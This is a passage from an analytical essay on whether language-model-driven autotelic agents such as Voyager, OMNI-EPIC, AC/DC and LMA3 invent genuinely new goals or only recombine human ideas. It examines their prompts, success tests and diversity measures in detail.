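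This is less impressive because people had already thought of copper swords. Team CoFH's *Swords* (2017) documents an unofficial Minecraft add-on with a copper sword that survives 175 uses and does 4.75 points of damage, alongside swords of tin, lead, silver and bronze. GPT-4's training data may well have included a description of such a sword. Players also wanted copper equipment in the official game. In *Copper, Blocks and Oxidation Feedback*, a discussion on Mojang's website about the update that introduced copper, the first comment asks for copper armour and tools. Mojang's eventual reasons for adding them were similar to the players'. According to Nintendo Life's *Minecraft is updating copper to make it more useful* (2025), the developers had noticed that people mined a lot of copper and then left it in storage.

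Some of the players' ideas went further than GPT-4's. In *Copper tools*, another discussion on the same site, one player proposed a copper sword that does four points of damage when new, then five, then six as it oxidises, and that summons lightning during thunderstorms. The increasing damage would give players a reason to wear their swords out. The proposal still combines familiar parts (Minecraft already has lightning and copper that oxidises), but it adds a new rule for how a weapon behaves, whereas GPT-4's proposal only filled a gap in an existing pattern.

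The copper sword therefore fails the first two of the four checks, because it had a close precedent and needs no new definition. Its success test was easy to state (is there a copper sword in the inventory?), but no attempt could have passed it in 2023. People could already have stated any further goals it led to, such as repairing the sword.

Still, the case is a reason not to dismiss recombination. GPT-4 combined two familiar concepts into something its environment didn't contain, and professional game designers later decided that the same thing was worth making. The case doesn't show whether GPT-4 is good at this, because Wang and colleagues don't say how many non-existent items it proposed in total. They give one example that looks less inspired, an "acacia axe". Minecraft makes the same wooden axe from any kind of wood, and GPT-4 switched to that after the error message. The two copper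 items should count as one success, since both depend on the guess that copper would become a material for equipment.

In Wiggins's terms, the copper sword Voyager proposed was an aberration. Voyager puts every task it can't complete on one list, which the prompt introduces as "Failed tasks that are too hard", so an impossible sword goes on the same list as a difficult one. The agent also has no way to ask for the game to change. Mojang has since added copper swords, so a copy of Voyager running on the 2025 version could propose the same task and succeed without any change to the agent.

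### Letting the agent see what it builds

If the success check excludes most building tasks, a better check should allow them. Wang and colleagues found a hint of this when Voyager built a house and a Nether portal, a gateway to another part of the game, with human help. A person either looked at the screen and took over as critic or broke the job into small steps.

Smyth and Suglia (2025), in *VoyagerVision*, replaced the person with a model that can interpret images. They switched Voyager to GPT-4o and supplied screenshots from the agent's point of view, so that the critic could see whether a wall was standing. They also rewrote the prompt that proposes tasks:

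| | Voyager | VoyagerVision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall aim | Discover and accomplish as many diverse things as possible | Build as many diverse things as possible |
| Building tasks | Forbidden | Encouraged |
| Sample first task | Obtain a wood log | Create a pole of wooden planks, 3 blocks high |
| Evidence for the critic | Text about the agent and its surroundings | The same, plus a screenshot |

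The agent did start building, completing an average of 2.75 different structures over twelve runs of 50 rounds each. Its building tasks succeeded 39% of the time. Smyth and Suglia describe the structures as "relatively straightforward" and comparable to those in a separate test, where they asked for a pole, a wall, a staircase, a pyramid and a Nether portal. In that test, the critic marked 20 of 50 attempts as successes. A manual check confirmed 18 of them and found that the other two, both pyramids, had failed.

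So a different success check does allow different goals, but in this case the researchers thought of building, removed the ban and supplied the pole as an example. They also ran a version with screenshots and almost none of these changes to the prompt. That version, which was for gathering resources, took about as long to reach an iron pickaxe as the same model without screenshots (27 rounds against 25). Because the ban was still in force, this run doesn't show whether an agent that gains sight would start building on its own. Testing that would need a run with screenshots, no ban, and no mention of building.

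The video scoring in *SIMA 2* covers far more kinds of task. The scores still reflect human judgment, because the researchers adjusted the scoring instructions until the results matched people's preferences between pairs of attempts. They also prompted Gemini for tasks that the agent could probably achieve from where it stood. This makes practice efficient but does little to encourage strange proposals.

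### What Voyager can change

Voyager can't change its rules for what counts as a goal. Wang and colleagues wrote the task patterns and the bans, and Mojang decided what exists in the game. The changes to these rules came from Smyth and Suglia or from Mojang.

Voyager's way of searching for tasks is also fixed, which is easy to miss because so much else in the agent grows. GPT-4's weights and the instructions for proposing tasks stay the same. Extra information appears after five or fifteen tasks, on a schedule the researchers set in advance. The growing list of completed tasks changes what GPT-4 proposes, but only as an input to the same search. The system retrieves skills from its library when GPT-4 writes code, not when it proposes tasks, so skills affect new goals only through the tasks they helped to complete.

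A few sentences in Voyager's prompt set the standard for which tasks are worthwhile. They specify tasks that are "novel and interesting" and mention rare resources and better materials. Nothing the agent experiences can change this standard, so the agent could collect copper for a thousand rounds without coming to rate another kind of achievement more highly.

According to this diagnosis, Voyager explores a space that people defined and occasionally proposes a combination just outside it. GPT-4 has considerable freedom in writing programs to pursue a goal, but it cannot write the agent's environment or a new kind of test for success.

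## Does writing tasks as code take OMNI-EPIC beyond recombination?

Voyager could only complete tasks that Minecraft's designers had made possible. OMNI-EPIC removes much of that limit because a language model writes each task as a program that builds the scene, gives the reward and tests for success. In terms of the pair g = (z, R), the model writes both the description and the test, as well as much of the world. The research team, which includes two of the people behind OMNI, presented *OMNI-EPIC* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in April 2025.

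### From three seeds to a running program

The agent is R2D2, the barrel-shaped robot from *Star Wars*, simulated in the physics engine PyBullet. It can roll forwards or backwards, turn either way, jump, or do nothing, but it can't pick anything up. The researchers started the archive with three tasks: crossing a rainbow-coloured bridge with gaps, climbing ten steps, and kicking a ball between two posts.

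In each round, the program picks a task from the archive at random and compares embeddings to find the most similar ones. It builds a prompt with up to five tasks that the robot has learned and five that it has failed. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, then proposes a new task in words. The prompt's instructions require the task to be learnable, and also novel, creative, surprising or useful to people. They include real-world tasks and video games as recommended inspiration, and they exclude mazes and any task that involves grabbing, carrying or stacking.

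Claude next turns the description into Python code. One function sets up the scene, one advances the simulation by one step, one returns the reward, and two more check whether the attempt is over and whether it succeeded. If the program crashes, Claude gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. GPT-4o then compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive, and the system discards the task if GPT-4o judges it uninteresting.

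If the task is kept, the robot trains on it for two million steps, or about an hour, starting with the behaviour it learned on the most similar earlier task. The success test is separate from the reward, because a reward has to encourage partial progress. For the task "run forward", the reward might depend on speed, whereas the test only checks whether the robot passed a certain point. When the robot fails, a model revises the program, perhaps by simplifying the scene, and the robot tries again. If the robot still fails, the task goes into the archive as a failure.

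OMNI-EPIC runs both language models at temperature 0, so the models always pick the most likely token. Almost all the variety in its tasks therefore comes from the prompts, which differ because the archive grows and the program picks a random task to start from.

### The long run and the short runs

Training takes time, so the researchers did one long run of 200 rounds without it, assuming that the robot would master every task. The generated tasks include one-on-one football, dodgeball, a search for a person in a two-storey building, and setting and clearing tables in a busy restaurant.

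The robot could not have done some of these tasks. The restaurant task requires it to stack dishes neatly, and another requires it to pick up bricks, metal scraps and planks from a construction site and put them in the right bins. The prompt ruled out both skills, but the run could not reveal the problem because no robot attempted the tasks.

The code for the construction site is also much simpler than the description. The description has a bulldozer pushing piles of dirt and an excavator swinging its arm, but in the program the bulldozer is a sliding yellow box, the excavator is a sphere moving in a circle, and there is no dirt. The robot "picks up" a brick by touching it, and the brick counts as placed once it touches the right bin. So z describes clearing a construction site, while R tests whether the robot has pushed fifteen blocks against three bigger ones and driven back to where it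 started.

The researchers also did five short runs with training. In the one they describe in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and GPT-4o rejected 1 as uninteresting. The system adapted to the failures. For example, after the robot couldn't get through a field of obstacles, the next version had fewer. The robot learned only 7 tasks when the researchers left failed tasks out of the prompt, and none when they removed the request for learnable tasks.

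Fifty people watched videos of the robot's attempts, and their judgements matched the success test 72.7% of the time. How good that is depends on how many of the videos showed successes. In the run with 16 successes and 6 failures, someone who always answered "yes" would also have matched the test 72.7% of the time (16 of 22 tasks).

Some of the tests are clearly wrong. In one task, the robot has to push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall. The test only checks whether the robot is touching the wall, which it could do by driving around the box. Other tests are too strict. To cross one of the bridges, the robot is supposed to reach a platform three metres wide, but the code requires it to be within 25 centimetres of the centre. Writing tests as code lets OMNI-EPIC propose far more kinds of goal than Voyager could, but the robot sometimes pursues a different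 goal from the one in the description.

### Where the moving bridge came from

That bridge is from task 4, which the researchers use to show how the archive helps. One of the seed tasks was a bridge with gaps. Task 1, the first that Claude added, was a bridge without gaps whose five segments moved up and down. In task 4, Claude proposed a bridge with gaps and moving segments, and the robot learned to cross it by building on what it had learned in task 1.

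The recombination is visible in the code. In both moving bridges, the height of segment i at time t, relative to the starting platform, is

hᵢ(t) = A · sin(2π(t + iφ) / P)

where the amplitude A is one metre, the period P is two seconds, and φ sets how far each segment is out of step with the one before. Claude reused this line from task 1, changed φ from 0.4 to a third of a second, and put one-metre gaps between the segments. Task 4 is a combinatorial novelty, and a sensible one, since both kinds of bridge test how well the robot times its jumps.

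The moving segments are harder to explain, because nothing in the three seed tasks moves by itself. The long run also produced buttons and levers, which no seed contains. *OMNI-EPIC* cites these additions as evidence that the system's tasks diverge substantially from the seeds.

But Claude was also given standing instructions, which mention "dynamically moving objects" and call for details of how they move. The researchers also included several worked examples in the prompts. In one, the robot jumps onto a boat and presses a button to cross a pool of lava, and in another it touches a lever to open a door. Self-moving objects, buttons and levers were therefore all in the prompts before the first round. Moving platforms are also common in video games, so Claude would have learned about them in training even without the examples.

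The long run's most elaborate task is perhaps a better candidate for something new. The robot has to kick a rolling ball through five sliding gates, in order, and make it stop in the matching target zone after each one. The discs that mark the zones spin and reverse direction whenever the ball passes through a gate, but this doesn't affect the score. Quite possibly nobody had described this exact task before, but it still fails the second of the four checks, because it is croquet with moving parts added and needs no new definition.

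### What the two scores count

The researchers compared OMNI-EPIC with two reduced versions. One had no task archive. The other, "learning progress only", had no request for interesting tasks in its prompt and skipped GPT-4o's check.

The first comparison used cell coverage, a measure of how varied an archive is. The researchers computed an embedding of each task's description and code, then reduced it to two numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the tasks differ most. They laid a grid over the resulting map and counted the cells that contained at least one task:

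cell coverage = |{cell(τ) : τ is in the archive}|

Coverage is the number of different cells the tasks land in, so for 200 tasks it can range from 1 to 200. In long runs without training, OMNI-EPIC covered significantly more cells than either control (p < 0.05). Each version had only three runs, which could not have given much stronger evidence. If two versions were equally good, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that all three runs of the first beat all three runs of the second. In the short runs, the trend was similar but not always significant.

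The control without an archive shows roughly what the language model would propose without the agent's history. OMNI-EPIC's higher coverage suggests that the archive lets the model propose additional tasks. However, the control was probably at a disadvantage because it ran at temperature 0, where the model gives nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. A fairer control would draw its 200 tasks at random from the model's distribution.

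The second measure extends one called ANNECS, the "Accumulated Number of Novel Environments Created and Solved". A task adds one to ANNECS if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the agent when the system creates it, and if the system eventually solves it. ANNECS-OMNI also requires a language model to find the task interesting compared with those already solved:

ANNECS-OMNI = Σ L(τ) · S(τ) · I(τ)

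where L, S and I are each 1 if task τ is learnable, solved and interesting, and 0 otherwise. Over five runs of each version, OMNI-EPIC again scored significantly higher than both controls. Its count was still rising when the runs ended, which the researchers call a "new high watermark" for the field.

OMNI-EPIC scored the same on ANNECS as on ANNECS-OMNI, so the extra condition excluded none of its tasks. This is unsurprising, because GPT-4o had already filtered out the tasks it found uninteresting. The condition could therefore lower only the scores of the controls, one of which had no such filter. OMNI-EPIC also scored higher than the controls on plain ANNECS, so its lead doesn't depend on the extra condition. But the runs lasted only about 25 tasks, and both measures are running totals, which can never fall.

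Neither measure compares the tasks with anything people have written. An archive copied from a book of children's games could score well on both if the robot could learn the games.

### Darwin Completeness

The researchers' larger ambition is "Darwin Completeness", the potential to generate any possible learning environment. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia and one of the team's senior members, introduced the idea in 2019. OMNI-EPIC writes tasks in Python, which is Turing-complete, meaning that with enough time and memory a Python program can carry out any calculation that a computer can. Simulating a task is a calculation, so a system that writes Python could, in principle, create any task that a computer can simulate. The researchers acknowledge that OMNI-EPIC can't yet do this, because it writes code for only one simulator. They propose letting it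 modify other simulators or write its own.

The argument is sound, but it shows very little about what the language model will do. A program that strings random characters together and runs the result as Python is also Darwin Complete, though it would almost always produce an error. The researchers warn that searching so large a space could be intractable, and they rely on the language model to find the parts worth exploring. The model can do this only because of what it learned from human writing, so using it to make the search practical also ties the search to human ideas.

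Writing tasks as code widens the range of possible goals. For example, OMNI-EPIC could test the drumming goal that the simulated kitchen ruled out by recording when each spoon touches the pot. Code can also override the simulated physics. The program moves the bridge segments by giving them a new position at each step, without any force pushing them. Later tasks can reuse these inventions, as task 4 did.

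OMNI-EPIC still can't change its rules for what counts as a goal. The researchers fixed the simulator, the robot, the list of forbidden skills and the functions that each program must contain. Within those limits, OMNI-EPIC explores a much larger space of goals than Voyager does.

### Could a growing archive leave human ideas behind?

The researchers say they can't rule out that OMNI-EPIC's environments resemble ones in the training data. They believe the environments are new because they searched online and didn't find the same ones, and they argue that the tasks would be useful in any case. They also suggest that, with a growing archive of discoveries, the model could generalise "well outside the distribution of human data", but they leave this for future research.

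The online search is reasonable evidence that Claude didn't copy whole environments, but much weaker evidence that the ideas are new. A construction site with fifteen pieces of debris, two vehicles and three bins of a stated size is unlikely to have an exact match anywhere, even though every part of it is familiar.

The suggestion about the archive is more interesting, but researchers disagree about it. In Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?* (2024), Clune hopes that a system like this one, with a large enough library of stepping stones, "will depart from its human origins". Jakob Foerster, a computer scientist at Oxford, says such systems aren't truly open-ended, because their language models learned from human data and no longer change. Julian Togelius of New York University calls language models "super normie", but thinks this may help when the aim is something new that isn't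 too strange.

The long run gives little support to Clune's hope. If the archive were leading the model beyond familiar ideas, the late tasks should be stranger than the early ones. But task 196 is dodgeball, and in task 197 the robot jumps over gaps in a platform, which is close to the first seed. The researchers chose which tasks to print in full, so the rest may include a stranger one, and 200 rounds gives an archive little time to grow. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o are also far behind current models. Foerster's second point seems stronger, because a model that never changes has to get everything new from its prompt.

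### Interesting to whom?

OMNI-EPIC defines a worthwhile task in its instructions to GPT-4o, and the definition is lenient. A task passes if it is novel, creative or surprising, fun to watch, useful to people, or not too easy. Meeting one condition is enough, which may be why GPT-4o rejected only one task in the run described above. Two of the conditions, fun to watch and useful to people, have nothing to do with what the robot would learn.

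Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, object to this whole approach. They argue that OMNI in effect selects tasks that a human would want to learn next. People and current AI systems learn differently and know different things, so a task that teaches a person a lot may teach an artificial learner very little. They add that a language model has no special insight into what it is about to learn, and may be a poor guide in areas where people have no intuitions.

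Their alternative defines interestingness through compression instead of human taste. Everything the learner has experienced so far, together with a new item, is written as a string of bits, and the measure is the length of the shortest program that produces the string within a given number of computation steps. Allowing more steps can shorten this program but never lengthen it, and each drop in length corresponds to finding a pattern. On this view, an item is interesting if further drops are likely. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the chance of another drop shrinks exponentially as the gap since the last one grows. Experiments on three very simple computing systems showed the same trend, but choosing tasks for a robot is a much harder problem.

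The objection is a good one, but it doesn't show that a standard without human taste would choose better goals. Such a standard might reward an agent for endlessly rearranging silverware, as earlier formulas could, or it might find something valuable that only looks pointless to us, and it could be hard for us to tell which.

Two members of the OMNI-EPIC team have since tried a standard that depends more on the learner. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, had a language model write practice levels for Craftax, a game of exploration and combat. When choosing an old level to build on, their system favours levels with high learnability,

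p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate. This is zero for levels that the agent always or never completes, and highest when it succeeds half the time. The agent's average return was 17% higher than with the best competing method, and it won some late-game fights that agents trained by earlier methods never won.

The goals became narrower, however. Each one combines achievements that Craftax already defines, and the agent practices them to master that one game. The model can rewrite details such as how much damage a weapon does, but the game engine stays the same.

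### Evolving the models along with the tasks

In both systems, the agent learns but the language model that proposes the tasks doesn't. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) goes further with AC/DC, a system from the company Sakana AI that makes language models the learners and evolves a population of them alongside the tasks.

AC/DC starts with at least three language models that developers have adapted from the same base model. It creates new ones by merging pairs. If θ₀ stands for the base model's weights and θ₁ and θ₂ for the parents', the child's weights are

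θ = θ₀ + w₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + w₂(θ₂ − θ₀)

for some choice of w₁ and w₂, plus a little noise. The system keeps children that do well or that solve different tasks from the models that outperform them.

The tasks are questions in subjects such as engineering, science and creative writing, and each comes with a program that scores the answer. A larger language model, which Dai and colleagues call the "scientist", writes new tasks by modifying old ones. The scientist makes a task harder, makes it easier or writes a new variant, depending on how many of the current models pass the original. A judge model then compares the new task with the three most similar tasks in the archive.

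Evolving the tasks seems to help. With groups of eight models, the share of benchmark questions that at least one model answered correctly was 3.62 percentage points higher than when the models evolved on a fixed set of tasks. Three expert reviewers rated 47 of the tasks. They considered 68.9% of them unlike standard benchmark questions, compared with 10.2% of questions taken from benchmarks, and 37.8% creative, compared with 6.1%.

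Those ratings show that AC/DC doesn't just copy existing tests, but a question can be unlike any benchmark and still be familiar to people. One of its tasks was to explain a computer science idea with an analogy. Three of the evolved models compared the idea to finding a book in a library, following directions in a city and solving a maze.

The three systems differ in what learns and in what makes a task worthwhile, but in each of them a fixed model writes the tasks:

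| | OMNI-EPIC | Dreaming in Code | AC/DC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What learns | A separate agent for each task | One game-playing agent | A population of language models |
| What counts as a goal | A description with a Python test, run in PyBullet | A combination of Craftax achievements | A question with a scoring program |
| What writes the goals | A fixed language model | A fixed language model | A fixed "scientist" model |
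| What makes a goal worthwhile | A second model finds it interesting | The agent sometimes succeeds at similar levels | Some models can solve it, and a judge finds it new |

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed scientist limits what AC/DC can explore. The evolving models' pass rates influence the scientist's proposals, but only as another input to the same search. The standard for keeping tasks is also fixed, and one part of it works against unusual goals. If none of the current models can solve a task, AC/DC replaces it with the task it came from. This removes broken questions, but it would also remove good questions that are still too hard for the current models.

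Dai and colleagues suggest that the evolved models could eventually take over the scientist's job. The system would then change how it searches for goals, which none of these systems can do now. The merged models would still get their weights from models trained on human text, so the change might not take the search very far. AC/DC gets most of its new skills by recombining its starting models, and the researchers list this as a limitation.

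## What goals do autotelic agents set when a language model describes their behaviour?

Voyager and OMNI-EPIC choose a goal and then attempt it. LMA3 ("language model augmented autotelic agent") gets many of its goals after it acts, when a language model describes what it has achieved. Colas and colleagues built LMA3 in 2023 to put their argument about culture into practice, using ChatGPT as a rough substitute for the people who would comment on a child's play. Because this kind of agent can adopt something it did by accident as a goal, its environment has more influence on what it attempts next.

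### Acting first, naming the goal afterwards

LMA3 works in CookingWorld, a text-only kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. The agent reads a description of its surroundings and picks a command, such as slicing a potato. Of the 143 commands, 30 to 50 are possible at any moment. Each episode lasts 25 steps and starts with the kitchen in the same state. A full run has 10,000 episodes.

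In the first episode the agent acts at random. ChatGPT, in the role of "relabeler", then reads the record and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, intended or not, with the step at which it achieved each one. If the agent tried to fry a potato but only opened the fridge and moved an apple, it can gain two new goals. The idea comes from hindsight experience replay, an older technique that treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another.

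In the pair g = (z, R), the relabeler supplies the description z. ChatGPT, given a separate prompt, supplies the test R by reading the record and deciding whether the agent did what z describes. This test is used to check the relabeler's claims and to judge later attempts.

The agent saves the commands that led to each goal and replays them to reach that goal again, which works because the kitchen never changes. If it finds a shorter sequence, it keeps that one instead. Colas and colleagues chose this simple method to limit the number of calls to ChatGPT, which already cost about $240 per run.

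For the first 4,000 episodes, the agent picks its goals at random from those it has collected. After that, ChatGPT generates them. It receives the previous episode and up to 60 goals that the agent has achieved, and chains two to four of these goals into a larger one. For example, it proposed serving a roasted sliced potato with a fried diced apple, which the agent could do by dicing and frying the apple, slicing the potato and putting the potato in the oven. The agent sometimes cuts the last part of a chain short, and it fills any remaining steps with random commands, favouring those it has rarely used. Episodes can therefore include events that neither the agent nor ChatGPT planned.

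### Nine thousand descriptions

LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions in a run, but many of them must mean the same thing. In one of the generator's plans, the agent has to "pick up" an apple and "take" a potato, then put one in the "cupboard" and the other in the "kitchen cabinet". Colas and colleagues therefore also measured how many kinds of goal there were, using the first word of each description as its kind. They borrowed a formula that ecologists use for the diversity of species:

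D^q = (Σ pₛ^q)^(1/(1−q))

Here pₛ is the share of goals that begin with word s. With q = 0, the formula counts the kinds of goal. As q approaches 1, rare kinds count for less. An agent with 98 "slice" goals, one "hide" goal and one "waste" goal would score 3 with q = 0 and about 1.1 as q approaches 1. LMA3 scored higher than its reduced versions on both measures, although the formula still counts "grab" and "pick up" as different kinds.

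The researchers also wrote 69 goals, such as frying the red apple, opening the fridge and following the recipe in the kitchen's cookbook, but did not give LMA3 this list. After training, they searched LMA3's saved command sequences with a program that could recognise all 69 goals, and found that LMA3 had an average success rate of 98%. A version without the goal generator or the researchers' more elaborate prompt examples also reached 98%, so relabelling and random exploration were enough.

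Before that search, the rate was lower. The agent had achieved some of the 69 goals but never learned that it had, because ChatGPT described something else in the same episode.

ChatGPT also makes mistakes as a judge. In 100 episodes that people had labelled, it rejected 9% of the real successes (about five episodes) and accepted 9% of the failures (about four). A wrongly accepted failure could do lasting damage because the agent keeps the shortest sequence for each goal, so a short sequence that fails would replace a longer one that works.

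### Eleven examples and a great many recipes

The relabeler's prompt includes worked examples of good descriptions. One version of LMA3 used 11 simple ones, such as "roast a white onion" and "open the trash can". The full version used more elaborate examples instead, including "open three containers" and "slice and cook an orange ingredient". This change produced a lasting increase in the diversity of the agent's goals, whereas adding the goal generator increased it only slightly.

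The goals also became more abstract, but this is less surprising given how abstraction was measured. Colas and colleagues counted descriptions that contained words such as "and", "two" or "three", or category names such as "ingredients" and "container". Several of these words appear in the new examples. In rewriting the reasoning that accompanies the examples, the researchers had also told ChatGPT that mentioning consecutive steps is an interesting way to describe a goal. At least part of the gain therefore came from ChatGPT copying a style that people had just shown it, much as OMNI-EPIC's buttons and levers were already in its prompts. Even so, the effect on category names was small.

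A handful of example lines in the prompt could influence 10,000 episodes, so it helps to read them before crediting the agent with an abstract goal.

The goal generator produced less varied goals than the relabeler. Colas and colleagues report that its complex goals all involved preparing a recipe, with different ingredients or a requirement that the meal be vegetarian or colourful, but one of the goals they print only rearranges an apple and a potato in a cupboard. They attribute the lack of variety to the narrowness of CookingWorld, which is set in a kitchen.

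That can't be the whole explanation, because the relabeler used the same model in the same kitchen and produced "waste food" and "wield the knife". It had more chances, with up to ten descriptions per episode, but its task was also different. When ChatGPT is prompted for things to do with a knife, an apple and an oven, it suggests what people normally do with them. The relabeler has to describe an episode that was partly random, including events with no normal purpose. I expect describing episodes to produce odder goals than asking for suggestions in most environments, though nobody has tested this directly.

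### Is "waste food" a new goal?

Colas and colleagues point out that some of LMA3's goals, such as "waste food" and "tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer", use abstract verbs that never appear in CookingWorld's own text. CookingWorld tracks where an apple is and whether the agent has sliced it, but it doesn't represent what food is for, which determines whether the apple has been wasted. Voyager's critic, which mostly checks the inventory, would have had difficulty judging such a goal. LMA3 can pursue it because success is judged by ChatGPT, which was trained on text that includes many complaints about waste.

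The goal is therefore new to the environment and to the agent's archive, but ChatGPT brought in a concept that people already know. The goal fails the first of the four checks because it has obvious precedents, and the second because it needs no new definition.

An imported abstraction can still be useful because it groups events that look different. Throwing away an apple and leaving a cooked potato uneaten are both ways to waste food, and an agent with the general idea could look for others. LMA3 instead saves one sequence of commands for "waste food" and replays it, so in practice the goal means repeating what the agent did the first time.

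"Tidy up the kitchen" adds even less, because the rest of the sentence only requires the agent to put the knife in the drawer. A judge who read that requirement literally would count the goal as met even if the kitchen were still a mess. The abstract words make the goal sound broader without changing what the agent has to do.

None of the LMA3 goals that Colas and colleagues print groups events by a pattern that people had not already picked out.

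### Swapping words and matching captions

LMA3 grew out of IMAGINE, an agent that had no pretrained language model. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) placed IMAGINE in a two-dimensional playground where it could move around, grasp objects, and make animals and plants grow. After each episode, a program acting as a caregiver described what the agent had done.

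IMAGINE then made new goals by swapping words. If it had received both "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treated "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, and could turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". Some of these goals were impossible ("grow red lamp") or ungrammatical ("go bottom top"), and only about 45% of the imagined goals were achievable.

The goal of growing a plant only recombined words the agent already knew, but practising it taught the agent something nobody had told it. The caregiver never mentioned growing plants. The agent knew that animals grow when they get food or water, so at first it brought plants food and water equally often. Only water makes plants grow in the playground, and the agent learned from the environment to bring it more often as it practised its imagined goals. Its success rate on goals that the caregiver never described was 76%, compared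 with 51% for an agent that couldn't imagine goals.

The same experiment shows how vocabulary limits an agent's goals. The researchers kept the word "flower" out of the caregiver's descriptions. The playground contained flowers and the agent could grasp them, but it could never imagine a goal that named one because it didn't have the word to swap in. Colas and colleagues later noted that descriptions also limit goals more subtly. People mostly describe objects, their attributes and what one can do with them, and goals recombined from those descriptions keep the same focus.

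ELLM, which Du and colleagues tested in Crafter, has a different limitation. It rewards the agent by matching captions of its actions to goals proposed in advance. Colas and colleagues object that this confines the agent to behaviours the captioner can describe and to goals visible in a single moment. LMA3's judge reads the whole episode, so it can handle a goal such as bringing the onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher.

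ELLM can also miss things that the captioner could describe. In Crafter, the language model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, and Du and colleagues note that such an omission can permanently keep an agent from learning a key skill. If the agent made a pickaxe by accident, it would receive no reward, because no proposed goal matched. A relabeler could have added making a pickaxe to the agent's list of goals from the same episode.

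### Do the newer agents invent goals?

The best-known later agents in this line mostly choose among goals that someone else has supplied. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) studied how an agent can decide what to practise when there are far too many goals to try. Their agent lives in Little-Zoo, a text world where each goal combines an instruction with a starting scene. The main training runs used 25,000 of the roughly 20 million combinations. Four in five were impossible. For example, in a scene without water, the agent can't grow the plants it needs before it can grow a lion.

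MAGELLAN trains a language model to estimate C(g), the agent's chance of achieving goal g, and compares the current estimate with an older one:

progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

MAGELLAN's agent mostly practises goals with high estimated learning progress, meaning those where it predicts its chance of success is changing fastest. The estimates use the meaning of the goals, so success at growing one plant also raises the estimated chance of success with similar plants. MAGELLAN was the only method to reach at least 90% success in every category without experts grouping the goals in advance. Its ranking of goals changes with experience, but it always uses the same formula to rank them. In the tests with new goals, the researchers supplied those goals to replace the earlier ones.

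In *HERAKLES*, Carta, Gaven and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that some other mechanism has already produced the goals and their rewards. Their agent turns goals it has mastered into skills it can use for harder ones. Even choosing well among goals is still difficult. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared models with people in an environment where each picked their own goals, and none of the models showed the full range of human exploration.

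Relabelling has become more careful, but researchers now use it mainly to get more training data. *AgentHER* (2026) looks for a goal that each failed run of a language-model agent did achieve. It accepts the goal only if the agent's observations support every factual claim in it and two separate model judges are both sufficiently confident. This check is stricter than LMA3's, and an open-ended agent could use it too. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relabels a robot controller's failures to help it learn its original task. Neither method uses the new descriptions to look for other goals that might be worth pursuing.

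### What the environment can add

This is a pity, because description after the fact seems the likeliest way for an environment to supply something new. When a language model proposes a goal in advance, the goal has to be one that the model would think of. A relabeler works under a looser condition. The chance that it gives the agent goal g after an episode is

P(g) = Σ P(τ) · P(g | τ)

where the sum runs over every possible episode τ. The first factor depends on the environment and on the agent's actions, including the random ones. The second is the chance that the model, having read the episode, describes it as g. A goal can be extremely unlikely in advance and obvious afterwards. In the simulated kitchen, the model might never propose cooking an egg by leaning it against a hot pot, but if the agent happens to leave an egg there and it cooks, the description is easy to write. The IMAGINE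 researchers made a similar point about human teachers, who can describe what a learner has done even when nobody knows in advance what effects are possible.

In a recent example, Cloos and colleagues left thirteen agents on a simulated island. Six discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher than one thrown from the ground, because the jump adds to its speed. The agents recorded the technique in their notes in ordinary English and could use it later. One agent asked whether the throw would work before testing it, so this isn't purely a case of describing an accident. The designers hadn't known that their simulator allowed these higher throws, but throwing while jumping is familiar to anyone who has watched basketball.

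CookingWorld allows fewer surprises because its designers wrote the sentence that reports the result of each command. ChatGPT therefore receives each individual event already described in human terms. With at least 30 options at each of 25 steps, more than 10³⁶ episodes are possible, but anything new in them has to come from the order and combination of familiar events.

The describer also has to decide what to mention. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, studied this in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary science, where their agent worked towards freezing and boiling water. A program called the "social peer" reported what the agent had achieved. Selective reports worked better than exhaustive ones, which filled the agent's memory with so many detailed goals that it made only trivial discoveries. But selection has a price. If Gₐ is the set of goals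 the agent has discovered and G_SP is the set that the peer considers relevant, then

Gₐ ⊆ G_SP

and no amount of exploration will change that. In this experiment, the limit was especially tight, because each goal had to be an exact string from the game's text, such as "a substance called sodium chloride".

For LMA3's relabelled goals, G_SP is everything ChatGPT might say about an episode. This set is far larger, but the same limit applies. ChatGPT can mention at most ten things, and if an event has no name, it will probably use the name of the most similar event that has one. If an egg leaning on a hot pot cooked only when the pot was also full, ChatGPT might just write "cook an egg" and leave out the pot's role, which is the interesting part.

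LMA3 can't correct this over time because the vocabulary it uses to describe behaviour doesn't grow. The relabeler's prompt contains the latest episode and the researchers' examples, but no earlier descriptions. A useful new term in ChatGPT's description of episode 500 wouldn't be in the prompt for episode 501. The goal generator receives some earlier goals, but it only chains them together.

On the three-part diagnosis, LMA3's rules are therefore unusually broad, but it can't change them. A goal can be anything that ChatGPT will mark as achieved in a 25-step episode. Its search uses fixed prompts and a fixed model, although the generator's input changes as the list of goals grows. Its standard is the relabeler's instruction to describe the most "interesting, impressive, novel or creative" achievements. Colas and colleagues suggest that a future relabeler should track the agent's progress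 and describe harder goals as it improves. That would tie the descriptions more closely to the agent's own history, but the relabeler would also need to keep the terms it invents.

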